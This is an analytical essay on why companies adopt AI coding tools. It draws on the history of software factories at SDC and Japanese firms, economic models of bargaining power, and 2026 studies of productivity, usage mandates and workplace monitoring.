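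Munson admitted that the split did not produce better requirements at the start, but it did show when they were incomplete. On an ordinary project, unfinished requirements tended to merge into the programming without senior managers noticing. The split therefore improved oversight, and it did so because executives wanted to see more of the work.

### A good record with little behind it

About ten large projects went through the factory between 1976 and 1978. According to Munson and the company history, all finished on time and within budget. Cusumano later reported that managers named one exception, a communications system for the Los Angeles police. Even nine out of ten would have been remarkable, because the company's projects usually overran.

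However, SDC never published data from any of them. The claim rests mainly on what the man who ran the factory recalled about ten years later, and on a history an SDC employee wrote for the company. Munson said he had kept careful statistics and his successors let them lapse. But Atchley said that when he arrived in 1977, while Munson was still in charge, nobody was keeping accurate figures on productivity, quality, code reuse or whether projects met their schedules. Atchley thought formal, independent testing had greatly improved quality, but he seriously doubted that the factory had cut costs.

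The US Department of Defense evidently liked the approach. In 1976 it hired SDC to help write guidance for buying military software, which the department later published in 16 volumes. Munson believed that two later military standards originated in the factory. The department's interest shows that a large customer also wanted predictable projects, but it doesn't show that the factory delivered them.

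### Why it closed

The factory needed a steady flow of work, which SDC did not have. The division was used to hiring programmers for a project and dismissing them when it ended. It could not build up a queue of military contracts for slack periods, because the government wanted each system by a certain date. When the specification for the Los Angeles police system took a year or more longer than planned, factory programmers sat idle. Munson wanted SDC either to spend its own money on keeping the staff or to add a margin to the price of each job, but executives refused to do either. He told them, in effect, that programmers were like machine tools, which a factory does not sell whenever they are not in use.

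Cusumano does not think uneven work is a sufficient explanation, because a company of SDC's size could surely have kept 200 people busy. The bigger problem was that project managers did not have to use the factory, and many chose not to. Some had lost their own teams when SDC set it up. They "wanted to be able to touch their programmer", as Atchley put it, and told their superiors, who seldom argued, that the customer insisted on having staff on site.

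These managers had reasonable objections too. They were paying for two sets of managers, one inside the factory and one outside. They remained responsible for the budget but could do little if the factory overspent. The factory's programmers also sometimes knew too little about the application, which mattered because someone programming a radar or banking system makes many small decisions that no specification covers. Munson came to agree with the managers about this, concluding that there was "no management or technical substitute for your people understanding the problem".

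Engineers disliked the arrangement for their own reasons. According to Munson, they wanted to follow a system "womb to tomb" rather than design one piece and pass it on. They also thought of themselves as professionals and resented the word "factory", which SDC stopped using after 1978. It is hard to tell how deep the resentment went. Atchley remembered many cartoons on the wall but said that for most programmers "life went on as usual".

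In 1978 SDC promoted Munson to spread the factory's methods across the company. New projects soon stopped arriving, and the programmers gradually moved back to the customers' sites. Something similar had happened after 1958, when SDC put programmers and engineers into separate departments that served all its projects. The department heads and project managers quarrelled over budgets, schedules and people's performance, and a year later SDC gave full authority back to the project managers.

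These events are hard to describe as a conflict between managers and workers. Mueller and Munson wanted to see into projects, while project managers wanted to keep their own staff, and the programmers who objected to the factory were on the project managers' side. The managers who opposed the factory showed the clearest desire for power over particular people at SDC, and they got their way. Top executives had spent several years and several million dollars developing the factory. If they had valued control for its own sake, they could have ordered everyone to use it or paid to keep it going through its idle months, but they did neither. A labour process theorist could plausibly reply that the executives depended too much on their project managers to force them, but this would be dependence on other managers, not on workers.

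### What made air defence cheaper

SDC worked on air defence systems for about thirty years, and Munson gave Cusumano the cost of the software for five of them. The software for SAGE cost over $100 million. The software for BUIC, its American backup system, cost about $30 million, for a system in Spain about $12 million, and for one in Morocco about $3.5 million. The software for Thailand's system, which SDC was still building in 1987, cost almost nothing.

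The last of these savings came from reusing code. The Moroccan and Thai systems ran on compatible Burroughs computers, so SDC could install nearly all of the Moroccan code in Thailand without changing it. That helped it win a $100 million sale.

The step from Spain to Morocco was different. SDC had intended to reuse code from BUIC in Morocco, but the computers were too dissimilar. Instead it reused the design and what its people knew. They did not have to work out again how interceptors move, which equations describe that movement or how to organise the data. Munson estimated that design made up about 40% of a system's cost and testing another 40%. A team that starts from a proven design can save on both, even if it writes every line of code again. The Moroccan software cost $8.5 million less than the Spanish software, more than twice what SDC then saved by copying the Moroccan code. (Anyone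 who copies code also copies the design inside it, so even the Thai system does not show what code is worth alone.)

We should treat these numbers with caution, partly because they are round figures from an interview. Cusumano calls the four later systems functionally equivalent, but SAGE was the first of its kind, and its builders had to invent much of what they needed. Computers and programming languages also improved, although inflation makes the fall in cost look smaller than it was. The factory accounts for little of the saving. It built the Moroccan system, but the largest saving, the $70 million between SAGE and BUIC, came long before it opened, and the Thai system came after it had closed.

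The series does suggest that much of the value of an old system lay in what people had learned by building it. SDC's attempts to reuse code between less similar projects suggest the same. The police system ran on the same type of computer as an earlier system for transferring money between banks, and some of the same programmers worked on both. Atchley recalled them saying, "I know I did it and I think we saved it". They usually found it easier to rewrite the code than to find it, and when they did find it they had to recode it. SDC had put all its software in a library, with documentation but apparently without a good index, and hardly anyone used the library. Munson therefore spoke of the "reuse of people". He thought the factory's main advantage was that the same programmers were still there when a similar problem came in again.

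### Steadier work in Japan

Hitachi also struggled, but it kept going. In the early 1970s it tried to build up a stock of reusable components and failed, because nobody knew how to write them. It also found that it could not impose a single process on both operating systems and customers' applications, so it wrote separate standards for each. It invested heavily in automated tools only after years of this. According to Cusumano, in 1970, 72% of projects were late reaching Hitachi's quality assurance department, but between 1975 and 1985 an average of about 12% were. Users reported 87% fewer defects per computer in 1984 than in 1978.

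Munson, who visited Japan in 1981, thought that Japanese software factories had two advantages over his. They had annual budgets instead of relying on one contract after another, so they could keep their staff. And they wrote mostly for their own company's computers, so their tools and code still worked on the next project. They also had suitable customers, who wanted software made to order but, by one estimate, asked for up to 90% of the same things from one project to the next.

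Toshiba took the factory idea furthest. From 1977, its factory in Fuchu, on the outskirts of Tokyo, wrote control software for power stations and industrial plants. Some of these power stations and plants had to run safely unattended, so the software had to be almost free of faults or able to tolerate them. Programmers wrote modules, ideally of 50 lines or fewer, and had to deposit a certain number in a shared library each month. Project managers agreed to productivity targets that they could meet only by reusing old work. The factory used software to track how much each person reused and to send managers regular reports.

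This is direct control, and according to Toshiba's figures it worked. Between 1976 and 1985, the code delivered per person each month rose from 1,390 lines to over 3,100, and major faults found after final testing fell from 7–20 per thousand lines to 0.05–0.2. Some of the productivity gain came from counting reused code. By 1985, 48% of the delivered lines came from existing software, so each person was writing only about 1,600 new ones a month. For a power station, the gain in quality matters more than the extra lines, and reuse probably explains much of that gain too, because the faults in old code have already been found.

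Fujitsu at first divided the work as SDC had, and in the late 1970s its systems engineers sent specifications to a factory that turned them into code. It ran into the same difficulties, because many projects needed close contact with the customer and some customers would not let confidential information leave their premises. Fujitsu responded by letting factory staff do the detailed design and eventually, on some projects, build the whole system. Better tools by then let less experienced programmers build complete systems on their own. Kraft had expected managers to break programming into smaller and smaller pieces, but at Fujitsu automation allowed the same people to plan and write the software, though they were less experienced.

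American observers worried that Japan was about to overtake the United States in software as it had in cars. Cusumano's *The "Software Factory" Reconsidered* (1987) seemed to support them. He surveyed managers at 38 facilities on 23 criteria and found the leading Japanese companies significantly ahead of most American competitors in factory-like methods. Two years later he put eight questions to managers at 52 facilities, 25 in Japan and the rest in North America. *The Process Spectrum in Software Development* (1989) reports no significant difference between the two groups in how much managers emphasised standard tools and processes. The Japanese facilities reused more code, 34.8% on average against 15.4%, but these percentages are rough because most facilities sent in only one manager's answers and companies counted reuse in different ways. Cusumano also notes that IBM was probably the first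 company to organise programming like a factory, in the mid-1960s, though it never used the term "software factory". American companies had adopted much of the practice without the name, which makes it less likely that factories reflect a peculiarly Japanese attitude to workers.

Japanese companies controlled software production well, but their software was not a commercial success. The study *Soft Policies and Hard Competition* concludes that Japan failed to develop an independent world-class software industry, partly because its customers insisted on customised programs. Cusumano had been more optimistic about the factories' prospects in 1991. In a later interview for the technology company TCS, he said that the Japanese had been good at quality but had not known how to make money from software itself.

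### Did factories drain knowledge or preserve it?

The companies hoped to need fewer experts. Cusumano found that they hired mainly graduates with no training in software and taught them a standard method, using tools that more expert people had built. This made the companies less dependent on experienced programmers. But he judged the work to be only relatively deskilled, because most projects still demanded technical ability and thought. Managers at the Japanese electronics company NEC decided that differences in skill and experience affected performance most, and put more effort into training.

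Before SDC built its software factory, each project team understood its system thoroughly because its members had worked on it from the start. When the project ended, the company dispersed the team and dismissed anyone it did not immediately need. The factory divided each system between designers who knew what the customer wanted and programmers who knew how the code worked, so fewer people would have understood the whole system during a project. But between projects it kept its programmers together, along with records of what they had built. This probably made it more likely that someone who had worked on a system was still at the company five years later.

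SDC's independent testers and formal handovers would have helped anyone assessing a later change, because they made people write down what they would otherwise have kept in their heads. But the unused library suggests there are limits to how far written records can replace the people who wrote them.

The Japanese factories later divided knowledge of their software between companies. Cusumano reports that over time in-house engineers came to do the critical design work, manage projects and check quality, while subsidiaries and subcontractors did most of the programming. By 1991, about half of the 4,000 people at Hitachi's original Software Works came from other firms. Hitachi's own engineers could presumably still explain why a system was built as it was, but they would have had to ask another company's employees many questions about the code.

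## Do productivity gains explain why companies adopt AI coding?

Companies usually say they adopt AI coding tools to get more done. Studies from 2026 confirm that engineers with coding agents write much more code, but find far smaller increases in finished software. Companies may therefore want something from the tools besides output. Economists have described two reasons a company that cares only about profit could prefer a less productive method. The method may weaken workers' bargaining position, or it may make costs easier to predict.

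### When producing less pays more

Suppose a company's engineers produce software worth 100 a year. The company pays them 60 and keeps 40. They can ask for 60 because nobody else understands the system, so the company would be in trouble if they left. Under a new method built around coding agents, they produce software worth only 96, and the tools cost 6. But other people could now take over the work, so the same engineers settle for 40, and the company keeps 50.

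Output after paying for the tools has fallen from 100 to 90, but profit has risen from 40 to 50. The engineers have lost 20, of which half went to the company as profit and half covers the lost output and the tools. The higher profit is enough reason for managers to choose the new method, even if they don't enjoy power.

This is an example of control only if pay fell for the same work. Suppose instead that the company needed a third fewer engineers, and those who left found jobs where they produced 20. Total output would then be 110, and the new method would be an ordinary improvement in productivity. The company's accounts would look the same in both cases.

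The economist Stephen Marglin made a historical argument of this kind in his 1974 essay "What Do Bosses Do?". In *Knowledge and Power*, Marglin (1984) summarised his argument that the detailed division of labour under capitalism owed more to the control it gave capitalists than to any efficiency gains that everyone shared. Critics have accused him of misreading the history of the factory. Even if they are right, the most profitable way to organise work can still differ from the most efficient, and later economists have worked out when this happens.

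*Organizational Design and Technology Choice with Nonbinding Contracts* (Stole and Zwiebel, 1993; later version in the American Economic Review, 1996) presents the most relevant model for engineers. In the model, employees can quit and the firm can dismiss them at any time, so either side can reopen a wage negotiation until production starts. Stole and Zwiebel intend the model for small firms and for people important enough to bargain individually, including "key engineers". In each negotiation, the firm and the employee split equally what they gain by staying together. If the employee leaves, the firm loses that person's work, and the remaining employees can renegotiate their pay.

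Consider a firm with two employees, neither of whom could earn anything elsewhere. It can choose between two technologies, and with either of them two people produce 6. With the first technology, one person working alone could produce 4. With the second, one person could produce only 2. Stole and Zwiebel show that the firm's profit is the average of what it would make with no employees, one and two, if it paid them only what they could earn elsewhere:

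- first technology: (0 + 4 + 6) / 3 = 3.33
- second technology: (0 + 2 + 6) / 3 = 2.67

The firm prefers the first technology because losing an employee would disrupt production less. The firm would still prefer this technology if two people using it produced only 5.5, since profit would then be 3.17. It would be giving up a twelfth of its output to depend less on each employee.

In the same model, a firm in this position hires more people than it needs, because each extra colleague makes the others less important. In one of Stole and Zwiebel's examples, the first employee produces 6 and the second adds only 1, although either could earn 2 elsewhere. The firm hires both because the second person's presence lowers the wage from 4 to 2.33. The firm also buys too little equipment that makes an extra employee more valuable, because employees capture part of the gain, and too much equipment that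 makes an extra employee less valuable. By this reasoning, a company worried about its engineers' bargaining power should be slow to buy a coding assistant that makes each of them more productive, and quick to buy an agent that can do their work.

### Power, skill and well-paid work

Braverman treated the loss of skill and the loss of power as nearly the same thing. Guy and Skott (2005) disagree in *Power-Biased Technological Change and the Rise in Earnings Inequality*. They point out that workers in deskilled jobs have often been powerful, as the history of industrial unions shows, while many skilled cooks and musicians have little power. They define power as an employee's ability to affect the employer's results through his or her choices. This power depends on how much the employee decides and how well the employer can see what is going on.

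Their clearest example is truck driving. Before the 1980s, employers had only a vague idea of where their trucks were. Satellite tracking later made it much harder for drivers to use slack in their schedules, but the job still took as much skill as before. Most technologies change both how closely employers can monitor workers and how much skill the job requires. Bar-code scanners, for example, made it harder for cashiers to undercharge their friends and reduced the skill they needed. Coding agents are probably more like scanners than satellite tracking, since they can take over skilled work and leave a record of it.

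Skott and Guy (2007), in *A Model of Power-Biased Technological Change*, work out what happens when employers get better at monitoring one group of workers. The monitored group works harder. Whether it also loses pay depends on how easily its work can replace the other group's. In one simulation, where replacement is not very easy, the monitored workers' effort rises by about 10% while their pay falls by about 12% relative to the other group's. When replacement is easier, the monitored workers can end up better off, because employers who can count on their effort want to hire more of them. Skott and Guy had low-paid workers in mind, so these figures are weak evidence about software engineers.

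Some evidence suggests that people who use AI work harder. Scientific American describes research from the University of California, Berkeley, in which employees at one American technology company took on more tasks and worked faster. But people with a better tool may attempt more whether or not anyone is watching them.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, provide statistical evidence that employers automate some jobs because those jobs pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. They call this extra pay a rent. For example, if a job pays 150, the worker's next-best job would pay 100, and a machine could do the work for 120, the employer saves 30 by buying the machine. The economy loses 20, because it spends 120 to free a worker whose labour is worth 100 in another job.

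Using American data from 1980 to 2016, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35% more than their alternatives. The cost savings raised productivity by 3%, but automating the wrong jobs offset 60–90% of that gain. Within groups of similar workers, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where we would expect to find people with unusually good jobs.

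These results do not transfer directly to programmers. Automation in this period mostly displaced workers without a college degree, and Acemoglu and Restrepo's definition of rent excludes high pay for specialised skills. A programmer who earns a lot because few people can do what she does is not receiving a rent in their sense, and replacing her with a cheaper tool is an ordinary saving. One who earns a lot because she alone understands her employer's billing system is closer to receiving one, since that knowledge is worth little to anyone else. In their model, employers compare a wage with the price of a machine, so the jobs in which workers had the most bargaining power disappear first even if managers do not want control.

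### Paying for a steadier method

A company may also accept a lower average profit in return for knowing what a project will cost. Suppose it has a contract worth 100 and can choose between two methods. The first is equally likely to cost 60 or 120, so its average cost is 90 and its average profit is 10. The second always costs 92 and earns 8. A company that can easily absorb a loss should choose the first.

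Now suppose that any loss causes a further 10 in damage, for example because a bank charges more for the next loan or a customer leaves. The first method then earns 40 or loses 30, an average of 5, so the steadier method is better even though it costs more. In this example, any further damage above 4 changes the choice.

System Development Corporation was in a similar position with its fixed-price contracts. A company with many small projects has less reason to worry because good and bad results offset each other. The manager of a bad project may still lose her job, though. In either case, the preference has nothing to do with the engineers' bargaining power, and their pay could be the same under both methods.

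Coding agents are not obviously a steadier way to produce software than human programmers. An agent will not resign halfway through a project, but if code arrives faster and reviewers send more of it back, some of the work has moved to review, which may be harder to schedule.

### What we would expect to see

The three aims should lead to somewhat different behaviour:

| | Productivity | Predictability | Bargaining power |
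|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage mandates** | Companies require the tools where they help and exempt people who do better without them | Everyone must use the same tools and procedures, including people they slow down | Managers press hardest on engineers who are difficult to replace |
| **Pay** | Depends on how scarce the remaining skills are, and may rise | Changes little | Falls for the same work, especially for people who were hard to replace |
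| **Staffing** | Grows or shrinks with demand for software | Stays steady, with some spare capacity | Shifts from a few key people to interchangeable ones, and may grow |
| **Weak results** | Managers fix the cause or cut back | Managers keep the tools if their estimates have improved | Managers keep the tools if engineers have become easier to replace |

No single measure, including pay, would settle whether companies adopt AI coding for productivity or to gain bargaining power over engineers. MIT Sloan describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on bookkeepers and accounting clerks, whose numbers fell by a third between 1980 and 2018 while their real hourly wages rose by nearly 40%. Computers had taken over the simpler parts of the job, and the remaining work required more expertise. AI agents could have the same effect on engineers, or they could take over the expert work and lower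 pay without anyone having planned it. Using pay to detect a bargaining motive would require comparing engineers of similar skill who differ in how hard they are to replace.

### Much more code, a little more software

The best evidence on what happens inside companies comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026, last updated in August). The paper uses data from Jellyfish, whose software shows managers what their engineering teams are doing. The data cover about 300 million events, including code changes, assigned tasks and calendar entries, at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

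Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare changes at a firm that had just adopted one with changes over the same months at firms that adopted later or not at all. This comparison is valid only if the early adopters would have changed in much the same way as the other firms without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depends largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and trials take, which should have little to do with how fast it is growing. The assumption is plausible, but the estimated gains would be too high if growing firms rushed the tools through approval, and too low if struggling firms did.

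Coding assistants had small effects. Firms added 12% more lines of code, 9% more commits (saved changes) and 5% more pull requests, and only the increase in commits was statistically significant. Agents had larger effects, with 30% more lines, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests, all statistically significant. These are averages for whole firms, so they include engineers who hardly used the tools.

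Chen and Stratton then looked at how many assigned tasks and whole projects the firms finished. Firms track these in a program called Jira and close a task once its code is in use. The estimated effects of both assistants and agents were small, positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. For agents, Chen and Stratton could rule out an increase of more than 12%. Tasks might have grown larger, which would hide a gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each one and found that the average predicted time did not change.

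Pass-through, the share of a gain in coding speed that appears as finished software, was therefore low. Even if finished work rose by the full 12%, that increase would be only about 40% of the increase in lines of code and about half of the increase in pull requests. Much of the rest seems to have been held up in code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes.

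The firms did not shed many staff either. Chen and Stratton rule out that adopting agents reduced total employment by more than 2.9%. Their estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%, so the data are compatible with a loss of one engineering job in ten. We would expect no detectable job loss if agents had not yet raised output much. The result is also compatible with a bargaining motive, since a firm can make its engineers easier to replace without replacing any of them.

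### Where the extra code goes

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found the same pattern among individual developers, with much larger numbers. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and combined public records with Microsoft's data on who used which tools. They matched each adopter with someone who had been similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Developers from the same year would have been a poor comparison because many were probably using AI without leaving a trace.

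They distinguish three generations of tools: autocomplete assistants, agents that work while the developer watches, and agents that work alone. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, by 140% with the first kind of agent as well, and by 180% with all three. For people who had adopted all three, the gains shrank at each stage on the way to a finished product:

| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | about 1,630% |
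| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The increase in releases is about a sixth of the increase in commits and less than 2% of the increase in lines of code. Lines of code are a poor baseline because a longer program is not necessarily better.

The increase in commits is nine times what Chen and Stratton found for agents, mainly because the two studies measure different things. Demirer and colleagues average each developer's percentage change, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 50 to 100. Less active developers also gained more. The study follows people who had definitely started using a tool. People often adopt a tool when they are about to start a burst of work, so Demirer and colleagues tested their method on two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects.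 Their data exclude companies' private code, where a control motive would operate.

They explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines what it receives from the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and planning. If a stage receives *A* times as much as before and human effort does not change, its output grows by a factor of

*G* = [*θA*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

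Here *θ* is how much the stage depends on what it receives, and σ is how easily extra input can replace human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so code is a poor substitute for the effort that follows it. If we set *θ* at one half for illustration, doubling the supply of code raises a stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply raises it by only 26%. Because they estimated σ from the shrinking gains, it measures the bottleneck but isn't independent evidence that people cause it.

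Industry reports are consistent with this. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, cites data on 28 million automated workflows from CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code. The data show much activity on draft versions of programs, but the amount reaching the main version was flat or falling. O'Reilly also quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

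In the model, output stays capped as long as the later stages need people. A company that cares only about productivity therefore has a strong reason to reduce human review, even though review is also a safeguard. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI reduced it for speed. If most companies stop human review, we will not need a control motive to explain it.

Demirer and colleagues also checked whether the new software found users. In four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, the number of new apps had risen since the middle of 2025, though the size of the increase varied widely between marketplaces. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not rise, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. Either the additional apps were not very good, or users had not discovered them yet.

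### From slower to faster

A well-known trial from early 2025 seemed to show that AI tools slowed coding down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked experienced open-source developers to list the tasks they planned to do, then randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. This result could have been used to argue that companies were buying the tools for control rather than productivity.

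That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025. Ten of the original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and 47 new ones finished them 4% faster. Both intervals include zero, ranging from 38% faster to 9% slower for the original developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones.

METR considers even these figures unreliable and thinks the true gains are probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand, which were likely the ones where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task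 took.

### Why weak results don't reveal a motive

Low pass-through would point to a control motive if managers knew about it, expected it to last and kept paying for the tools anyway. Most managers probably don't meet all three conditions.

Many companies probably do not know whether AI coding tools make them more productive. A manager can easily see that her engineers are producing 30% more code, but the effect on finished software was too small for Chen and Stratton to measure precisely with data from 718 firms. A single company with a few hundred engineers has little chance of detecting it, because the number of projects it finishes varies from quarter to quarter for many other reasons. Asking the engineers doesn't solve the problem, since METR found that developers' estimates of their speedup can be quite unreliable. A manager may therefore sincerely believe that the tools are working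 much better than they are.

Managers who know that bottlenecks limit the gains may expect the gains to come later. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers behind the GitHub study expect better AI to relieve the bottlenecks. By then, a company that already uses agents will have had time to reorganise its reviews and testing.

Competition gives companies another reason to adopt AI coding. Suppose a manager thinks there is a one in five chance that coding agents will soon halve her rivals' costs. She may sensibly pay for agents now, even if they haven't helped her yet, because she could lose the business by adopting them late. Her rivals can reason the same way, so they may all end up with tools that have not yet improved anyone's results.

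The tools may also be worth buying as they perform now. In the first example above, they cost 6 for every 100 of output, so a company whose wage bill did not change would profit from any increase in output above 6%. Chen and Stratton's results do not exclude an increase that large. If the tools cost only 1, a 2% increase would more than cover them, and a study of this kind could easily miss it.

Each of these explanations is also compatible with a control motive, because a manager who hopes for later gains may also be pleased that her engineers have become easier to replace. But we can't infer that from the weak results alone.

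### The case for the simple explanation

The simple explanation is that companies adopt AI coding because it makes programming more productive and will soon do so even more. The trend supports this. In Chen and Stratton's data, agents raised the number of pull requests by more than four times as much as assistants did. Demirer and colleagues found that each new generation of tools added to the gains of the last. Releases rose by 10% with autocomplete and by 30% once developers had all three generations. Coding activity in both datasets ends in March 2026, and the GitHub study includes only people who adopted a tool by December 2025. The results are therefore limited evidence about the agents that companies were buying later in 2026, and they are more likely to understate the current gains than overstate them.

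Programmers also adopt the tools without being told to, which supports this explanation. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions by American developers on GitHub. Many of the developers in these studies were working on open-source projects, where they had no manager to satisfy, and some of METR's participants would not give up AI for half of their tasks even for $50 an hour. They may be wrong about how much time AI saves them, but a technology that programmers choose for themselves would probably have spread through companies even if no manager had worried about depending on programmers.

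A defender of the control explanation can answer that programmers decide which tools to use on their own projects and how, while at work the company decides whether an agent assists them or replaces part of their job. This is fair, but it narrows the claim. Productivity, actual or expected, seems sufficient to explain why companies buy coding agents at all, though bargaining power could still influence which tools they choose and who gets to refuse them. The theory's most distinctive prediction is about pay, but Chen and Stratton's main results concern code, finished work and jobs. Stronger evidence of a bargaining motive would come from a company that cut the pay of its hardest-to-replace engineers after introducing agents, and kept the agents even though it knew it was finishing less software.

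## What do AI usage mandates and monitoring reveal about managers' aims?

Since 2025, many companies have ordered their engineers to use AI, tracked who complied and considered the results in performance reviews. Some critics find the need for such orders suspicious. Dash (2025), in *AI first is the new return to office*, asked whether anyone's boss ever had to send a memo demanding that they use a smartphone. Usage mandates take a decision about working methods away from engineers, but they are weaker evidence of a control motive than they seem. Managers who care only about output also have reasons to issue them, and some companies backed away from usage targets as the bills grew.

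### From a memo to the performance review

In an early example from March 2025, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that using AI effectively was now "a fundamental expectation of everyone at Shopify", including himself. *Shopify CEO tells employees to prove AI can’t do jobs* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance and peer reviews. Teams that wanted to hire someone first had to show why AI could not do the work. Lütke explained that using AI well was "an unobvious skill" and that many people gave up after one disappointing answer. He left staff to teach themselves but asked them to share what they learned, including their failures.

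Large employers then began to measure how much their staff use AI. *JPMorgan begins tracking how employees use AI at work* (AI News, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that the bank sorts its roughly 65,000 engineers and technologists into groups such as "light" and "heavy" users, and that their use may influence their reviews. *Goldman Sachs' tech boss says tracking individual AI usage isn't useful* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Google has started to rate some engineers on their use of AI, though their managers may ignore it, and that the consultancy Accenture requires fluency in AI for promotion. Goldman Sachs can also see how much each employee uses AI, but Marco Argenti, who oversees its 12,000 engineers, prefers to watch how fast a team turns an idea into a working feature.

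Amazon set a target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week (Tilo, 2026, *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count*). It also had an internal leaderboard, Kirorank, which ranked staff by how many tokens (the small units of text that AI models process) they consumed. Some employees had agents do pointless tasks to climb the ranking, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing", and Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026. The company set the 80% target, but an employee created Kirorank, so the leaderboard is weak evidence of managers' aims. *Amazon Warns Engineers Against 'Tokenmaxxing' as AI Usage Targets Risk Backfiring* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports that Amazon said it had never meant the leaderboard to promote AI use for its own sake. Kirorank looks more like the games that Burawoy's machinists played with their quotas.

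### Managers can order the use but not the method

*Coercion is All You Need?*, a paper for the August 2026 meeting of the American Sociological Association, draws on interviews with software engineers at American technology companies about how AI tools arrived in their workplaces. It concludes that, so far, "this is not the deskilling of the 20th century". Taylor's managers collected machinists' knowledge before telling them what to do. Software engineers still hold the knowledge of their work, so executives have left them to work out how to get value from the tools. Yet executives still give orders about the tools that often don't match what engineers think the tools are good for. Engineers expect autonomy, and their position in the labour market depends entirely on their expertise, so such orders threaten both their professional identity and their livelihood.

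The author found five responses:

- **Adopters** treat working with AI as part of their profession and extend their expertise to cover it.
- **Jockeys** volunteer to run the compulsory tools for other people, which they hope will give them more power inside the company.
- **Peripheral users** obey the order, but only on tasks that they can keep apart from the core of their expertise.
- **Artisans** see code as a craft and the tools as a threat to it, and refuse to make AI part of their work.
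- **Ideologues** resist because they chose programming in order to avoid work that harms society.

The published abstract does not give the number of interviews, their dates or how common each response was. Interviews with engineers are also better evidence of how they reacted to the orders than of why executives gave them. But the study helps to explain why so many mandates are based on token counts or weekly use. Executives who do not know the best way to program with AI cannot prescribe it the way Taylor prescribed cutting speeds, so they can only insist that people use the tools and hope that they work out how.

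In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, Stoller (2026) interviewed Tim Seamans, who leads AI adoption at the cybersecurity company Mimecast. Seamans advises other companies to set goals for AI but calls prescribing how people use it an "absolute don't do". At a company that follows this advice, managers have direct control over whether engineers use AI, while engineers have responsible autonomy over how they use it.

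The responses also suggest that a mandate is a poor way to make engineers replaceable. A peripheral user may let an agent write her status reports but keep the difficult code for herself, so that she counts as a regular user but is as hard to replace as before. A jockey may gain bargaining power from the mandate. A labour process theorist could answer that the transfer of knowledge comes later, and that Lütke's request to share successful prompts is the start of it. That is possible, but colleagues have long taught each other tricks, and a company that only wanted better software would also encourage this.

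### Pressure, enthusiasm and longer hours

*Developers say AI use is driven by management pressure* (Sugue, 2026) reports the results of a survey of 1,000 developers in five countries, which the software company Adaptavist published in October 2026. In the survey, 52% said that, to meet their organisation's expectations, they used AI more often than necessary, and 47% said their employers judged them on how much they used it rather than on the quality of their work. More than half (58%) said AI use was becoming a formal performance metric, and 37% worried they could lose their job if they did not use it.

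Adaptavist has an interest in these results, because it sells products and services to software teams and argues that companies neglect developers' experience of their work. The results also reflect what developers believe about their managers, who might give a different account. Still, those beliefs alone can change how developers behave. If half of developers really use AI more than they need to, companies are paying for tokens that bring them nothing, which managers would not want under any of the explanations. This suggests badly designed targets more than a particular motive.

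Many developers nevertheless welcome the tools. Scientific American describes a Google research team's survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, in which more than 80% said AI had made them more productive. (Google sells coding tools, so it also has an interest in the answer.) The surveys are compatible, because a developer can find a tool useful and still resent a manager who counts how often she opens it. But 41% of Adaptavist's respondents would remove AI agents from the workforce if they could, so some of the hostility is towards the technology and not just towards orders to use it.

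People who use AI may also work longer. The Berkeley researchers found that employees worked more hours as well as taking on more tasks, and that some prompted AI during lunch, breaks and meetings. Their employer had not ordered them to use it. Multitudes, which helps businesses measure software teams, studied more than 500 developers and found that they merged 27.2% more pull requests and made 19.6% more out-of-hours commits. Its chief executive, Lauren Peate, said that developers had described feeling pressure to get more done, but the report does not prove that AI caused the change. Some of the extra commits could also have come from agents left running overnight.

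If the extra hours are real, some of the additional output comes from people working longer rather than faster. An employer benefits either way and has no obvious reason to find out how much comes from each. But the Berkeley case is evidence against treating longer hours as a sign of coercion, because people there seem to have worked longer out of enthusiasm, perhaps with some fear of falling behind.

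### Recording the work itself

Meta counted how often people used AI. In April 2026, it also told its US employees that it was installing software on their computers to record keystrokes, clicks and mouse movements and take occasional screenshots, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. Meta wanted the data to train AI agents. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that agents would "primarily do the work" while people directed them, reviewed the results and helped them improve. He also wanted agents to detect where people had felt the need to step in, so that the agents could do better next time.

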